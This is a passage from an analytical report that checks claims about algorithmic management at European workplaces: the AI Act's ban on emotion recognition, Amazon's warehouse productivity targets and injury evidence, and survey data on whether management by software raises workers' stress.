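The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which here means data about physical or behavioural traits such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text, so a program that marks an agent as "impatient" from a call transcript seems to fall outside it, even though the transcript was made from her speech. But the Commission's own example of written text is an article, and a court might treat a call transcript differently.

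Software may also measure a voice without inferring an emotion from it. The AI Act treats a raised voice or a whisper as a readily apparent expression, and detecting one counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer how the person feels. By the same reasoning, the Commission would let a broadcaster count how often its newsreaders smile. A call centre could probably mark agents down for speaking above a certain volume or faster than 180 words a minute, but not for sounding "irritated". The distinction may not matter to an agent who loses her bonus, although she can dispute a volume reading more easily than a judgement about her mood.

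The Commission would also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results do not reach HR and cannot affect her assessment or promotion. Coaching scores that feed into a bonus would fail this test. However, the article has no exception for training, and the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Even an employer who follows them therefore takes some legal risk.

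A bigger gap concerns customers' emotions. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect that a caller is angry or impatient, for example to help staff cope. Such systems are "high-risk" under the AI Act and carry extra duties, but the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawyers already tell companies to check their disclosures about emotion recognition, among other things, as in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

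A company could also score its agents by their customers' emotions. Suppose one agent mostly tells callers that the company has rejected their claims, while a colleague tells them their money is on its way. Far more of the first agent's callers will end the call angry. If the company cuts her bonus for that, it has used AI emotion recognition to judge her without inferring what she felt. The ban, as the Commission reads it, may not prevent this.

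The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers products that can infer emotions but are mainly meant for something else, such as transcribing meetings. It also says the meaning of "biometric data" is disputed. The GDPR uses the term only for data that can identify a specific person, whereas the AI Act's definition has no such requirement. The Commission applies the wider definition, but according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the AI Act's preamble), the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court preferred the narrower definition, much emotion-recognition software would fall outside the ban, because software can judge that a voice sounds angry without being able to identify the speaker.

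According to ITPro, the law that the Parliament requested in December 2025 would ban employers from processing data about workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states. That wording does not mention biometric data, so it could also cover emotions inferred from a transcript.

### Whether anyone enforces the ban

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. Searches found no fine or order for emotion recognition at work, though an authority could have opened an investigation without announcing it.

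In April 2026, *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece in the trade publication UC Today, predicted a first major case within the year and complained that suppliers had recalled no products in response to the ban. Because it is an opinion piece, it is only weak evidence of what suppliers were doing.

Every member state had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A country missing from the list may still have an active authority, but a worker there would find it harder to learn where to complain.

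The worker would also need to know that she had grounds to complain. If her employer tells her that the software analyses only the content of her calls, she has no easy way to check. An inspector could ask the supplier whether the product processes audio or only text, and what labels it produces.

If Romani meant software that infers workers' emotions from their voices, he was describing a practice the EU had banned 14 months earlier. A second ban would add little unless authorities enforced it. His complaint that EU law is "insufficient" is stronger for transcripts and customers' emotions, which the ban seems not to cover, though the GDPR still applies to both.

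### How often the software is wrong

The EU banned the practice partly because lawmakers doubted that it works. A recital in the AI Act refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, since the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. The recital lists limited reliability among the technology's main shortcomings.

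That is a judgement by lawmakers, who give no error rate. The Commission's guidelines support it by citing a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, but the review dealt with facial movements, so it bears only indirectly on voices. The union representatives Pannini and Benassi interviewed had suspicions about accents but no measurements. Independent tests of the products call centres use would be much better evidence, but they are hard to find.

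A correct answer is also hard to define. A model trained on listeners' labels learns which voices sound angry to other people. Call-centre agents are paid to sound friendly whatever their mood, so the model's output could match every listener's label and still be wrong about how the agent feels.

Even a system with a fairly low error rate can produce mostly false flags. In a hypothetical example, a call centre handles 1,000 calls, and the agent is hostile in 50 of them. The software catches 80% of the hostile calls, which is 40, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. About 70% of its 135 flags are therefore false.

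The supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 89.5% accurate, because it classifies 895 of the 1,000 calls correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate, since 950 of the calls were fine. A call centre considering the software should ask what share of the flags are correct, which depends on how rare hostility is among its own staff.

A manager could clear the innocent agents by listening to all the flagged calls, which would take 13 and a half hours at six minutes per call.

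Employers' main argument for scoring every call is that it gives a fairer picture of an agent than a small sample. Scoring more calls does help with random errors, which tend to even out, but not if the software consistently misreads a particular kind of voice. Suppose two agents take 200 calls each and are hostile in ten. The software catches eight of those ten for both agents, but it wrongly flags 10% of the first agent's other calls and 20% of the second's, because of her accent. The first agent ends up with 27 flags and the second with 46, although they behaved equally well. If the software scored another 2,000 of their calls, the second agent would still look much worse, and her manager might be even more confident that her behaviour was the cause.

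## Do automated productivity targets injure warehouse workers?

Automated productivity targets probably injure some warehouse workers. But the best evidence comes from the United States, and it is about how fast people work rather than the effect of having software set the pace. Nearly all of it concerns Amazon, whose methods other logistics companies are keen to copy.

### From a scan to a rate

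Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in the US and spent two years following workers' online forums. A worker logs in by scanning the barcode on her badge. A picker, who fetches the items customers have ordered, then scans the container, the shelf and each item. The software counts her items per hour, which workers call their "rate", and times the gap between scans. Managers can follow her rate on a laptop, and workers who fall short risk discipline or dismissal.

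A long gap between scans counts as "time off task". Workers told Cheon and Erickson that they had to explain gaps of more than three to five minutes, and one said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal. Managers can correct the record, but some workers thought this depended on being on good terms with them. The system once recorded one woman as on break for an hour while she was working.

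The rate has other faults. It falls when a conveyor belt stops, and a picker sent for popcorn machines will look slower than one sent for chocolate bars. According to one worker, the rate also includes break times. If so, a picker with a target of 100 items an hour and two 15-minute breaks in a ten-hour shift would have to pick about 105 an hour outside her breaks.

Workers also fool the system. One picker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them without walking to the shelves. Her rate rose sharply, so a high rate in the company's records does not always mean a worker was moving fast.

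### How a target can rise by itself

On the forums, workers described a standard of just over 200 items an hour for new pickers and 420 in peak season, or one item every 8.6 seconds. An employer could set such a target by timing the job or by using its staff's recent output. With the second method, the target can rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

Suppose a warehouse has ten pickers, who pick 82, 86, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, 114 and 118 items an hour. The software sets the target at their average, 100. The five slower pickers speed up to 100 to stay out of trouble, and the others carry on as before. The average is now 105, so that becomes the new target. Six pickers are below it, and when they catch up, the average rises to 107.8.

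The slowest picker now works 28% faster than at the start, although the four fastest have not changed their speed. If everyone kept catching up, the target would gradually rise towards 118, the speed of the fastest picker. Dismissals have a similar effect. If the company had fired the picker at 82 instead of waiting for her to speed up, the average of the other nine would have been 102.

This is an illustration, not Amazon's formula. An employer can avoid the problem by setting the target at a pace people can keep up safely and changing it only when the job changes.

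### The French case

The main European ruling on warehouse monitoring concerns data protection. In December 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three measurements that the authority considered illegal. "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error if a worker shelving items scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes.

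The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even very short pauses, and said the system put them under continuous pressure. It also thought Amazon did not need to keep every worker's detailed data for 31 days, since weekly statistics would be enough to assess and train people. But it did not rule against Amazon's high performance targets, and accepted that the demands of the business, including those targets, could justify using scanners to manage the work.

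Amazon called the findings factually incorrect. It said the 1.25-second rule gave staff time to inspect parcels and adopt a good posture, and that tracking idle time helped its teams spot breakdowns and safety problems. But it promised to drop the 1.25-second measurement and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to 30.

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in its favour on all three measurements. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, the court held that they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy and to healthy, safe working conditions. The court agreed with the CNIL that keeping the data for 31 days was unlawful, but cut the fine to €15 million.

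According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second rule did not require anyone to work at a particular speed, and that idle time was recorded only after ten minutes without a scan and did not govern legally required breaks. The court found that the third measurement applied only just before and after scheduled breaks, although the CNIL had described it as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes. The judges saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, so the case produced no ruling for the EU as a whole.

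Neither decision settles whether targets injure people. The dispute was about whether Amazon's use of data was proportionate, and a measurement can be lawful on those grounds even in a warehouse where the pace of work injures people. The most notorious of the three measurements also penalised workers for being too fast, which is the opposite of Romani's complaint.

### Amazon at the European Parliament

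On 28 January 2026, less than three months before Romani spoke, EMPL held a hearing on conditions in Amazon's warehouses. The company had not attended an earlier hearing in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing on working conditions in Amazon warehouses* (2026).

Maria Malinowska, a Polish worker whom Amazon had dismissed, was one of the witnesses. She and Oliver Roethig of UNI Europa accused the company of keeping workers under constant pressure and surveillance (Eunews, 2026). Malinowska also described unsafe standards in the warehouses, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon finally faces EU lawmakers over warehouse conditions*. Before the hearing, Joseph Mukoko, a union representative at a French warehouse, told the newspaper that management was always asking staff to increase productivity.

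Workers in Poland, Germany and France have given similar accounts to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. El Djoudi Laouedj, an area manager and union member in France, said of Amazon's treatment of its staff, "you are number 412, and you can be replaced by number 313". These first-hand accounts can't show whether injuries are more common under automated targets than without them.

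Stefano Perego, an Amazon vice president for operations who appeared with its chief legal officer, David Zapolsky, responded that the company's recordable incident rate in the EU had improved by 31% over five years. The rate counts work-related injuries that need more than basic first aid. He added that Amazon does better than the industry average "in countries where data is available", but he did not name them.

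A percentage improvement in injury rates is hard to interpret without the actual rates. A fall from 10 injuries per 100 workers to 6.9 is a 31% improvement, and so is a fall from 2.9 to 2. A falling rate also wouldn't show that the targets are harmless, since better equipment or training could have prevented more injuries than the targets caused.

The Brussels Times also reported that Amazon denied using technology to monitor its workers and did not explain how technology serves its productivity targets. The denial is hard to believe because Amazon, in its reply to the CNIL, had described software that lets its teams notice when someone stores items too fast.

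A report on the wider logistics industry by France's lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale, describes work that has sped up over the years and a high accident rate that official figures understate. Accidents are slightly less common in large warehouses. If these warehouses also track workers most closely, this is weak evidence against a simple link between tracking and injury, though they may also have better equipment or report fewer of their accidents.

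### Injury rates in the United States

The most detailed charges against Amazon come from the US Senate's health and labour (HELP) committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Its majority staff investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). They found that Amazon's warehouses recorded 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). They also found that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers were about twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024).

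An industry average that includes Amazon could explain much of the difference between "30% more" and "twice as likely". If Amazon employed half of all warehouse workers and had six injuries per 100 workers, while its competitors had three, the industry average would be 4.5. Amazon's rate would then be twice its competitors' but only 33% above the average.

Amazon objects to the comparison group because the buildings in question average 1,400 employees, and it argues that they should be compared with other employers of that size. Comparing by size is reasonable, but if Amazon ran most of the country's very large warehouses, it would largely be comparing itself with itself. Amazon also points out that its courier and express delivery operations had a rate of 6.3 in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. Those figures are for a different industry category, so they aren't relevant to the charge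 about warehouses.

The two sides also disagree about the injury trend. An Amazon spokesperson said injuries had fallen 28% since 2019, and injuries that led to lost working time had fallen 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds*. The Senate staff replied that Amazon was measuring from an "outlier year". The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, has also challenged Amazon's reading of its own data, according to Fast Company's *Amazon Says Its Warehouses Have Become Safer*.

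None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the targets. Amazon could report more injuries than its competitors because it makes people work faster, because it handles different goods or because it keeps better records.

### Amazon's internal studies

Amazon staff came closer to testing whether the targets injure workers. During the pandemic, the company temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. An internal study called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, and the team behind it asked Amazon to make them permanent. Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to the Senate staff's account in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

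Amazon calls the Soteria paper "analytically unsound". A second internal team had criticised its methods, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. But the first team had linked speed to injury, as Washington State's workplace regulators had. Amazon's spokesperson cited a decision by a judge in that state, according to Axios.

Soteria is valuable because it examined what happened when Amazon stopped punishing workers for being slow, a change that can be made without altering the shelves or the weight of the goods. But the pandemic also changed order volumes, staffing and hygiene rules. Giving workers more time off would by itself reduce injuries per worker, because they would spend fewer hours in the warehouse. A convincing analysis would have to count injuries per hour worked and separate the effects of ending the punishments, giving more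 time off and the other changes.

A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased. Amazon never introduced rules to keep workers below that limit, because of the possible effect on "customer experience", according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Workers told the committee they regularly exceeded the limit.

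The limit works out at 194 movements an hour, slightly below the rate that workers on the forums described as standard for a new picker. If each pick counted as one movement, someone picking 420 items an hour would reach 1,940 in just over four and a half hours. The actual time depends on what Amazon's researchers counted as a movement, but this is a rare case in which a safety estimate can be compared with a productivity target.

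Amazon denies that it gains speed by pushing people harder. It says it has delivered faster while reducing injuries, by keeping products closer to customers and cutting the number of steps in between. That may well be true, but a shorter van journey can speed up delivery whether the person who picked the item had to pick 200 items an hour or 420.

### What robots change

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Their data covered more than 140 US sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. Injuries counted as severe if they made the worker miss work.

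Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries. With robots, a traditional warehouse with 40 severe and 40 non-severe injuries would go from 80 injuries to about 95, while one with 60 severe and 20 non-severe injuries would drop to about 71.

Ravindran and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace. In the thousands of workers' online posts they analysed, people at robotic sites called the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and reported pick rates as much as two to three times higher. The rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

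That seasonal pattern is some of the best evidence that pace affects injuries, because a warehouse has much the same shelves and robots in busy and quiet weeks. But longer hours could also contribute. The Senate HELP Committee described Prime Day and the holidays as periods of intense pressure to work long hours, and tired people get hurt more easily at any pace.

At the Parliament's hearing, Perego said that robots reduce physical effort and the risk of accidents by bringing items to workers. This fits the fall in severe injuries, but he did not mention injuries from repetitive work.

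### Whether the target is to blame

Warehouse work would injure people even without productivity targets. *A Systematic Review of Work Organization, Work Environment, and Employment Conditions* links lifting and moving goods by hand during picking to a relatively high rate of back and wrist disorders, and identifies the type of goods and their position on the shelves as key factors. A target can add to the harm by making people lift more often, or by discouraging them from fetching a stool to reach a high shelf. To measure the extra harm, researchers would have to compare people who handle similar goods.

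Staff turnover complicates the comparison. If new workers get hurt more often and a warehouse hires hundreds of them before Christmas, injuries will rise even if the target stays the same. Turnover can also hide harm, since workers who can't stand the pace may leave before they appear in the injury figures, leaving behind an unusually fit workforce. Turnover may matter less in Germany, where Perego said around half of Amazon's logistics workers had been there for more than five years.

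Injury rates also depend on what gets recorded. If an employer gives a worker with a sprained wrist a desk job for two weeks, her injury counts as recordable but not as lost-time. This could partly explain why Amazon's lost-time rate fell by 75% while its injuries overall fell by only 28%. A shift from severe to non-severe injuries, like the one Ravindran and colleagues found, would have the same effect. Amazon denies systematic under-reporting and says that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, found only minor clerical errors.

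None of the European evidence described here isolates the effect of the software. A Danish project came close to measuring the effect of workload. Its protocol, *Physical and psychosocial work environmental risk factors of low-back pain*, describes a plan to combine company records of the number and weight of goods each warehouse worker handled with workers' text-message ratings of their back pain before and after every shift for three weeks. Such data could show whether handling more goods leads to more pain, but not whether someone handled more because of an automated target, a demanding supervisor or a busy week.

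A better test would switch off targets for individual workers in randomly chosen warehouses and keep them in the rest. If injuries per hour worked then fell there, the targets would be to blame. To test whether the software made things worse, a third group could keep the same targets but have supervisors check a paper count at the end of each shift. A worker in that group could rest for five minutes and catch up later unnoticed, whereas scanner software can flag the pause straight away.

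Romani's claim about "higher injury rates" is plausible on the present evidence, and the American studies support a link between the pace of work and injuries. He had less basis for blaming the software itself, or for assuming that the American results apply to European warehouses, which may have different targets, staff and safety rules.

There is even less basis for blaming AI. Calculating items per hour takes only simple division, and the measurements in the French case were fixed thresholds. The software that assigns pickers to locations is more complicated and may use machine learning. Perego told MEPs that Amazon had used robotics and AI "for many years", but he did not say that AI set anyone's rate.

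## Does management by software cause stress?

Software that manages people probably makes work more stressful for some of them, especially when it assigns their next task and tracks their location. But it can explain only a small part of the stress European workers report. The surveys also show little sign of the "escalating stress epidemic" that Romani, in the release EAKL reposted, said AI was contributing to.

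### Whether stress is rising

The newest EU-wide figures come from a spring 2025 survey for EU-OSHA, in which the polling company Ipsos interviewed 25,688 workers by phone across the 27 member states. Belli and De Keulenaer (2025), in *OSH Pulse 2025*, report that 29% of them had experienced stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by their work in the past year. Manuela Geleng of the Commission cited the figure at the April meeting, according to CEC European Managers.

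The figure was 27% in 2022. The two-point rise over three years is small, and changes to the survey may account for some or all of it. The 2025 questionnaire added two health problems to the list, and the 2022 interviews took place soon after the pandemic, an unusual time to ask about work and health. The share of workers reporting none of the listed problems also rose in almost every country, though a drop in infections probably explains much of that.

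Some national changes were much larger. In Greece, the share reporting stress, depression or anxiety rose from 37% to 49%, the highest in the EU. The share rose by five points in Estonia, Latvia and Romania. In Denmark, it was 19% in 2025.

The long-term trend depends on the starting year. In a European survey from 1996, 28% of workers reported work-related stress, according to *Research on Work-related Stress*, a review for EU-OSHA by Cox, Griffiths and Rial-González (2000). By 2005 the figure was 22%, according to EU-OSHA's *OSH in figures* (2009). The 2025 figure of 29% is seven points higher than in 2005 and one point higher than in 1996. Neither comparison is fair, because the EU has gained members since 1996 and the questions have changed. The 2025 question, for instance, also covered depression and anxiety.

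There is better evidence that work has become more intense. The European Parliament's background note for the April meeting, which draws on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, reports an increase in the EU since 2010. Men used to report slightly more intense work than women, but in 2024 women reported more. The note attributes this reversal mainly to emotional demands in sectors such as health and education, where most workers are women. Education is one of the sectors where algorithmic management is least common, so software is unlikely to explain much of the reversal.

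The word "epidemic" comes from the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), ETUC's research centre. The estimate of more than 10,000 deaths a year is based on the institute's work. The Brussels Times' *Workplace stress killing over 10,000 people a year in Europe* compares that estimate with the 3,286 deaths from workplace accidents in the EU in 2022. But one year's deaths, however many, can't show that the problem is escalating. The institute's later work on the cost of these illnesses can't show a recent rise either, because it used data from 2015, according to EUROGIP's *The cost of psychosocial exposure in the workplace* (2025).

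### Where the 60% figure came from

The Parliament's note also says that psychosocial risks have got worse since the pandemic, "with 60% of lost working days in the EU attributed to psychosocial issues". If that were true, these risks would account for more lost working days than flu, cancer, back pain and every other cause of absence combined.

The figure predates the pandemic by years. In 2015 the Irish Examiner's *Stress accounts for 60% of all lost days in the workplace* gave it as "up to 60%" and cited EU-OSHA. In 2009 EU-OSHA had made a weaker claim, that studies suggested stress was "a factor in" between 50% and 60% of lost days. Stress can contribute to an absence without being its main cause.

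That range matches two British estimates in Cox and colleagues' review. Kearns suggested in 1986 that stress-related disorders cause up to 60% of all absence from work. The review credits the other estimate, that at least half of all lost days are related to work stress, to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It also gives an American figure of 54%, from 1990. The Parliament's statistic about Europe after the pandemic therefore seems to be a British estimate from 1986 with the words "up to" removed.

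Other figures in the same review make 60% very hard to believe. Based on a survey of British workers in the 1990s, work-related illness was estimated to cause 19.5 million lost days a year, of which stress accounted for 5 million, or about 26%. Employers counted 200 million days of sickness absence of all kinds in 1998, and 5 million is 2.5% of that. Some British sources attributed 40 million lost days a year to stress-related disorders, but even that would be only 20%.

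These British numbers come from different years and methods, and people may not realise that stress is causing their headaches or bad backs. Still, 60% of 200 million would be 120 million days, three times the highest of these counts. The 60% figure is not a reliable measure of stress in the EU today.

### How software could cause stress

PEROSH (2025), a partnership of European safety institutes, applies several older theories of stress at work to algorithmic management. In one, people suffer strain when the demands of a job exceed their resources, such as time, help from colleagues or freedom to decide how to do the work. Another focuses on the balance between the effort people put in and the rewards they get.

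The claims handler in the earlier example could run into trouble on both counts. If the program opens a new claim as soon as she closes the last one, she loses the short pauses that let her recover. If it also fixes the order, she can no longer save the difficult claims for the morning, when she is fresh. Her supervisor used to review her work once a month, but the program tracks every hour, so one bad afternoon goes on her record. And if nobody can explain the score that decides her bonus, she doesn't know what would improve it and may try to do everything faster.

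The same program could also make her job easier. If she has 12 house fires and a colleague has two, it could share them out more evenly. It could also treat her more consistently than a supervisor who has favourites. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

Workers report some of these causes more often than others. In EU-OSHA's 2025 survey, 48% said that digital technologies determined the speed or pace of their work, 30% that the technologies left them working in isolation and 28% that they increased the workload. Only 16% said the technologies reduced their ability to decide how to do their work. Cockburn, the agency's director, had told the April meeting that digital technology was linked to higher work intensity and less autonomy. The survey supports the claim about intensity much more strongly than the one about autonomy.

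However, the survey question was very broad. "Digital technologies" included ordinary laptops and phones, so the 48% could include an accountant whose pace of work is set by her email, even if she likes that pace.

### Do workers managed by software report more stress?

EU-OSHA's survey also provides a rough check on whether stress rises along with management by software. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of workers whose employers used technology to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically fell from 30% to 27%, while stress went up slightly. Digital monitoring of workers fell by nine points in Estonia and ten in Slovakia, while stress rose by five points in Estonia and four in Slovakia. In Romania, both monitoring and stress rose by five points.

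The most monitored countries are also not the most stressed. Malta has the most digital monitoring in the EU, at 46% of workers, but only 23% of Maltese workers report stress, depression or anxiety. In Greece, 49% report it, though monitoring is close to the EU average. We can't tell from national figures whether the monitored workers in each country are the stressed ones, but the figures make it hard to blame software for any recent rise in stress across the EU.

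Surveys that compare individual workers are more informative. Eurofound's October 2026 study found that employees under algorithmic management were more likely to experience job strain, defined as demands exceeding resources. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for automated task allocation.

Monitoring was also the function most consistently associated with poorer health and well-being. Among employees already under job strain, those whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement. Eurofound describes this additional effect as small. Automated task allocation did not change the effects of strain, and automated scheduling may have slightly reduced them.

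These results come from one round of interviews, in 2024, so they can't show whether the software or the strain came first. Employers may prefer to monitor jobs that were already hectic. Employees under algorithmic management also reported more physical risks and more financial insecurity. Software that counts closed claims is unlikely to be the main cause of financial insecurity, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the kinds of jobs where employers use it.

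The JRC's analysis does more to allow for this. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues first calculated simple correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with stress was −0.01 for software that evaluates work and 0.03 for software that directs it, which means that direction by software accounts for less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in stress between workers.

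The researchers then compared groups of workers with a baseline group who use digital tools but face neither monitoring nor algorithmic management. They adjusted for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, income, length of service, union presence, firm size and country of birth. The 2% of workers who face every form of monitoring and algorithmic management reported more stress than the baseline group, by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely workers' answers typically vary). For the 7% whose location is tracked and whose work is directed by software, the difference was 0.08. Before the adjustments, the differences were 0.23 and 0.12, so these factors explained less than half of each gap.

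The 9% whose activity is monitored and evaluated by software, many of them in finance, were no more stressed than the baseline group. This looks like the reverse of Eurofound's result. In a later JRC paper, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that software that regulates tasks and pace was most strongly linked to loss of discretion and more intense work, and that combining several practices tended to make things worse.

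The two agencies may be classifying the same workers differently. A warehouse worker whose scanner times her, directs her and reports her location would count as monitored in Eurofound's study, but the JRC would put her in its small, heavily managed group. If workers like her are the most stressed, Eurofound will find that monitoring is harmful, while the JRC will find no extra stress among office staff who are only monitored and evaluated. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Eurofound looked at exhaustion and family conflict as well as strain.

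### The same software in different countries

The effect also seems to vary by country. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found the negative associations with job quality almost entirely in Central and Eastern member states. Results in Western ones were generally neutral. They argue that labour market institutions explain the difference. The JRC's earlier report suggested that works councils had limited the use of such software in Germany.

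If they are right, software that performs the same functions need not cause stress where employees have enough influence to soften a target or get a bad score corrected. But Western and Eastern member states differ in many other ways, including wages and the share of people working in manufacturing.

In a survey in Norway, which is outside the EU, Hilde Nagell found that algorithmic management was associated with higher stress, heavier workloads and less autonomy, even in a country with strong unions. Workplace conditions were particularly important to the outcome, according to a summary of her survey by FEPS, a centre-left think tank. The OECD experiment in three German firms that Aloisi and De Stefano cite is also relevant, though it tested consultation with workers rather than the software itself.

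### Experiments and studies over time

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring for much longer than algorithmic management, sometimes with experiments. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and almost none between monitoring and performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) also found that monitoring increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance.

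A correlation of 0.11 is small, but it is much larger than the JRC's. An experimenter can choose at random whom to monitor, which rules out the possibility that stressful jobs attract more monitoring. But a student who knows a computer is recording her for an hour may react quite differently from an agent who has worked under the same system for three years and depends on it for her bonus.

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) is one of the few studies of AI to follow workers over time. It used a long-running German household survey to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found no sign that exposure had damaged mental health on average, and physical health improved slightly, especially among workers without a degree. When the study instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI,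 it found small declines in satisfaction with life and work.

The German results can't show that the kind of AI Romani described is harmless. An occupation counts as exposed if AI can help with or take over its tasks, whether or not an employer uses AI to supervise anyone. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots became common at work. But the study does undermine the broader idea that the arrival of AI in an occupation is bad for workers' mental health.

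### How much of Europe's stress software could explain

A harmful practice can explain only a small share of a common problem if it affects a minority of workers and raises their risk modestly. Suppose that software manages 26% of workers, as Eurofound's survey suggests, and raises their risk of stress by 30%. The 30% is an assumption to show the arithmetic.

Out of 1,000 workers, 290 report stress, depression or anxiety. With these assumptions, the risk would be about 26.9% for the 740 workers whom software does not manage (199 cases) and 35% for the 260 whom it does (91 cases). If the risk were 26.9% for everyone, there would be 269 cases instead of 290, so management by software would account for 21 cases, or about 7% of the total.

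If *p* is the share of workers exposed and *R* is their risk divided by everyone else's, the share of cases that exposure explains is *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)). Here that is 0.078 / 1.078, or 7.2%.

The share of stress cases explained by management software depends on how many workers are exposed to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) puts exposure at 42.3% and estimates that it could reach 55.5% in the medium term. If exposure raises the risk of stress by the same assumed 30%, the software would explain 11% of cases now and 14% later.

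Measured effects can replace the assumption, but only roughly, because the studies report stress as a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. If the scores follow a bell curve and the highest-scoring 29% of workers count as stressed, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations raises that share to about 35%, a 22% higher risk. An increase of 0.08 gives a 10% higher risk. Another 43% of workers face a milder mixture of monitoring and management, and the JRC found a difference of 0.04 for them, or about a 5% higher risk.

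The same method converts the correlation of 0.11 from the experiments and surveys of electronic monitoring into a 28% higher risk, assuming about half the people in those studies were monitored. This is close to the assumed 30%, but it applies most directly to the 19% of employees whose performance is monitored by software.

| Basis of the estimate | Workers exposed | Increase in their risk | Share of stress explained |
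|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound's exposure figure | 26% | 30% (assumed) | 7% |
| European Parliamentary Research Service's exposure figure | 42.3% | 30% (assumed) | 11% |
| Siegel and colleagues' correlation | 19% | 28% | 5% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, two most affected groups | 9% | 10% or 22% | 1% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, with the milder group added | 52% | 5% to 22% | 3% |

All five estimates attribute the whole difference in risk to the software. This favors Romani's claim, because employers may be more likely to use the software in jobs that are already stressful. But surveys can also miss harm, because they don't reach people who have burned out and left their jobs, and some workers don't know that software manages them. The true figure could plausibly be somewhat above the JRC's 1% to 3%, but it would be surprising if it were large enough to make software a leading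 cause of stress in Europe.

The harm is also uneven. Among 100 workers who face every form of monitoring and management, about 35 would report stress instead of 29. These workers are only 2% of the EU total, but Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that they are 5% to 10% of workers in many Central and Eastern member states. In Poland, more than 20% of workers are in the next most affected group, where software tracks their location and directs their work.

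## What does EU law already require of employers?

An employer in the EU who uses software to manage people already has to justify the data it collects, keep a person involved in the most serious decisions and assess the risks to workers' health. Larger employers also have to consult workers' representatives before making big changes to how work is organised. But the EU's special duties for AI used to manage workers will not apply until 2 December 2027, and no EU law limits the pace of work that software can set for an ordinary employee.

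These obligations come from five laws. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which bind employers directly. The other three are the 1989 directive on health and safety, the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, and the 2024 Platform Work Directive. Member states have to write directives into national law before a worker can use them against a private company.

### The GDPR

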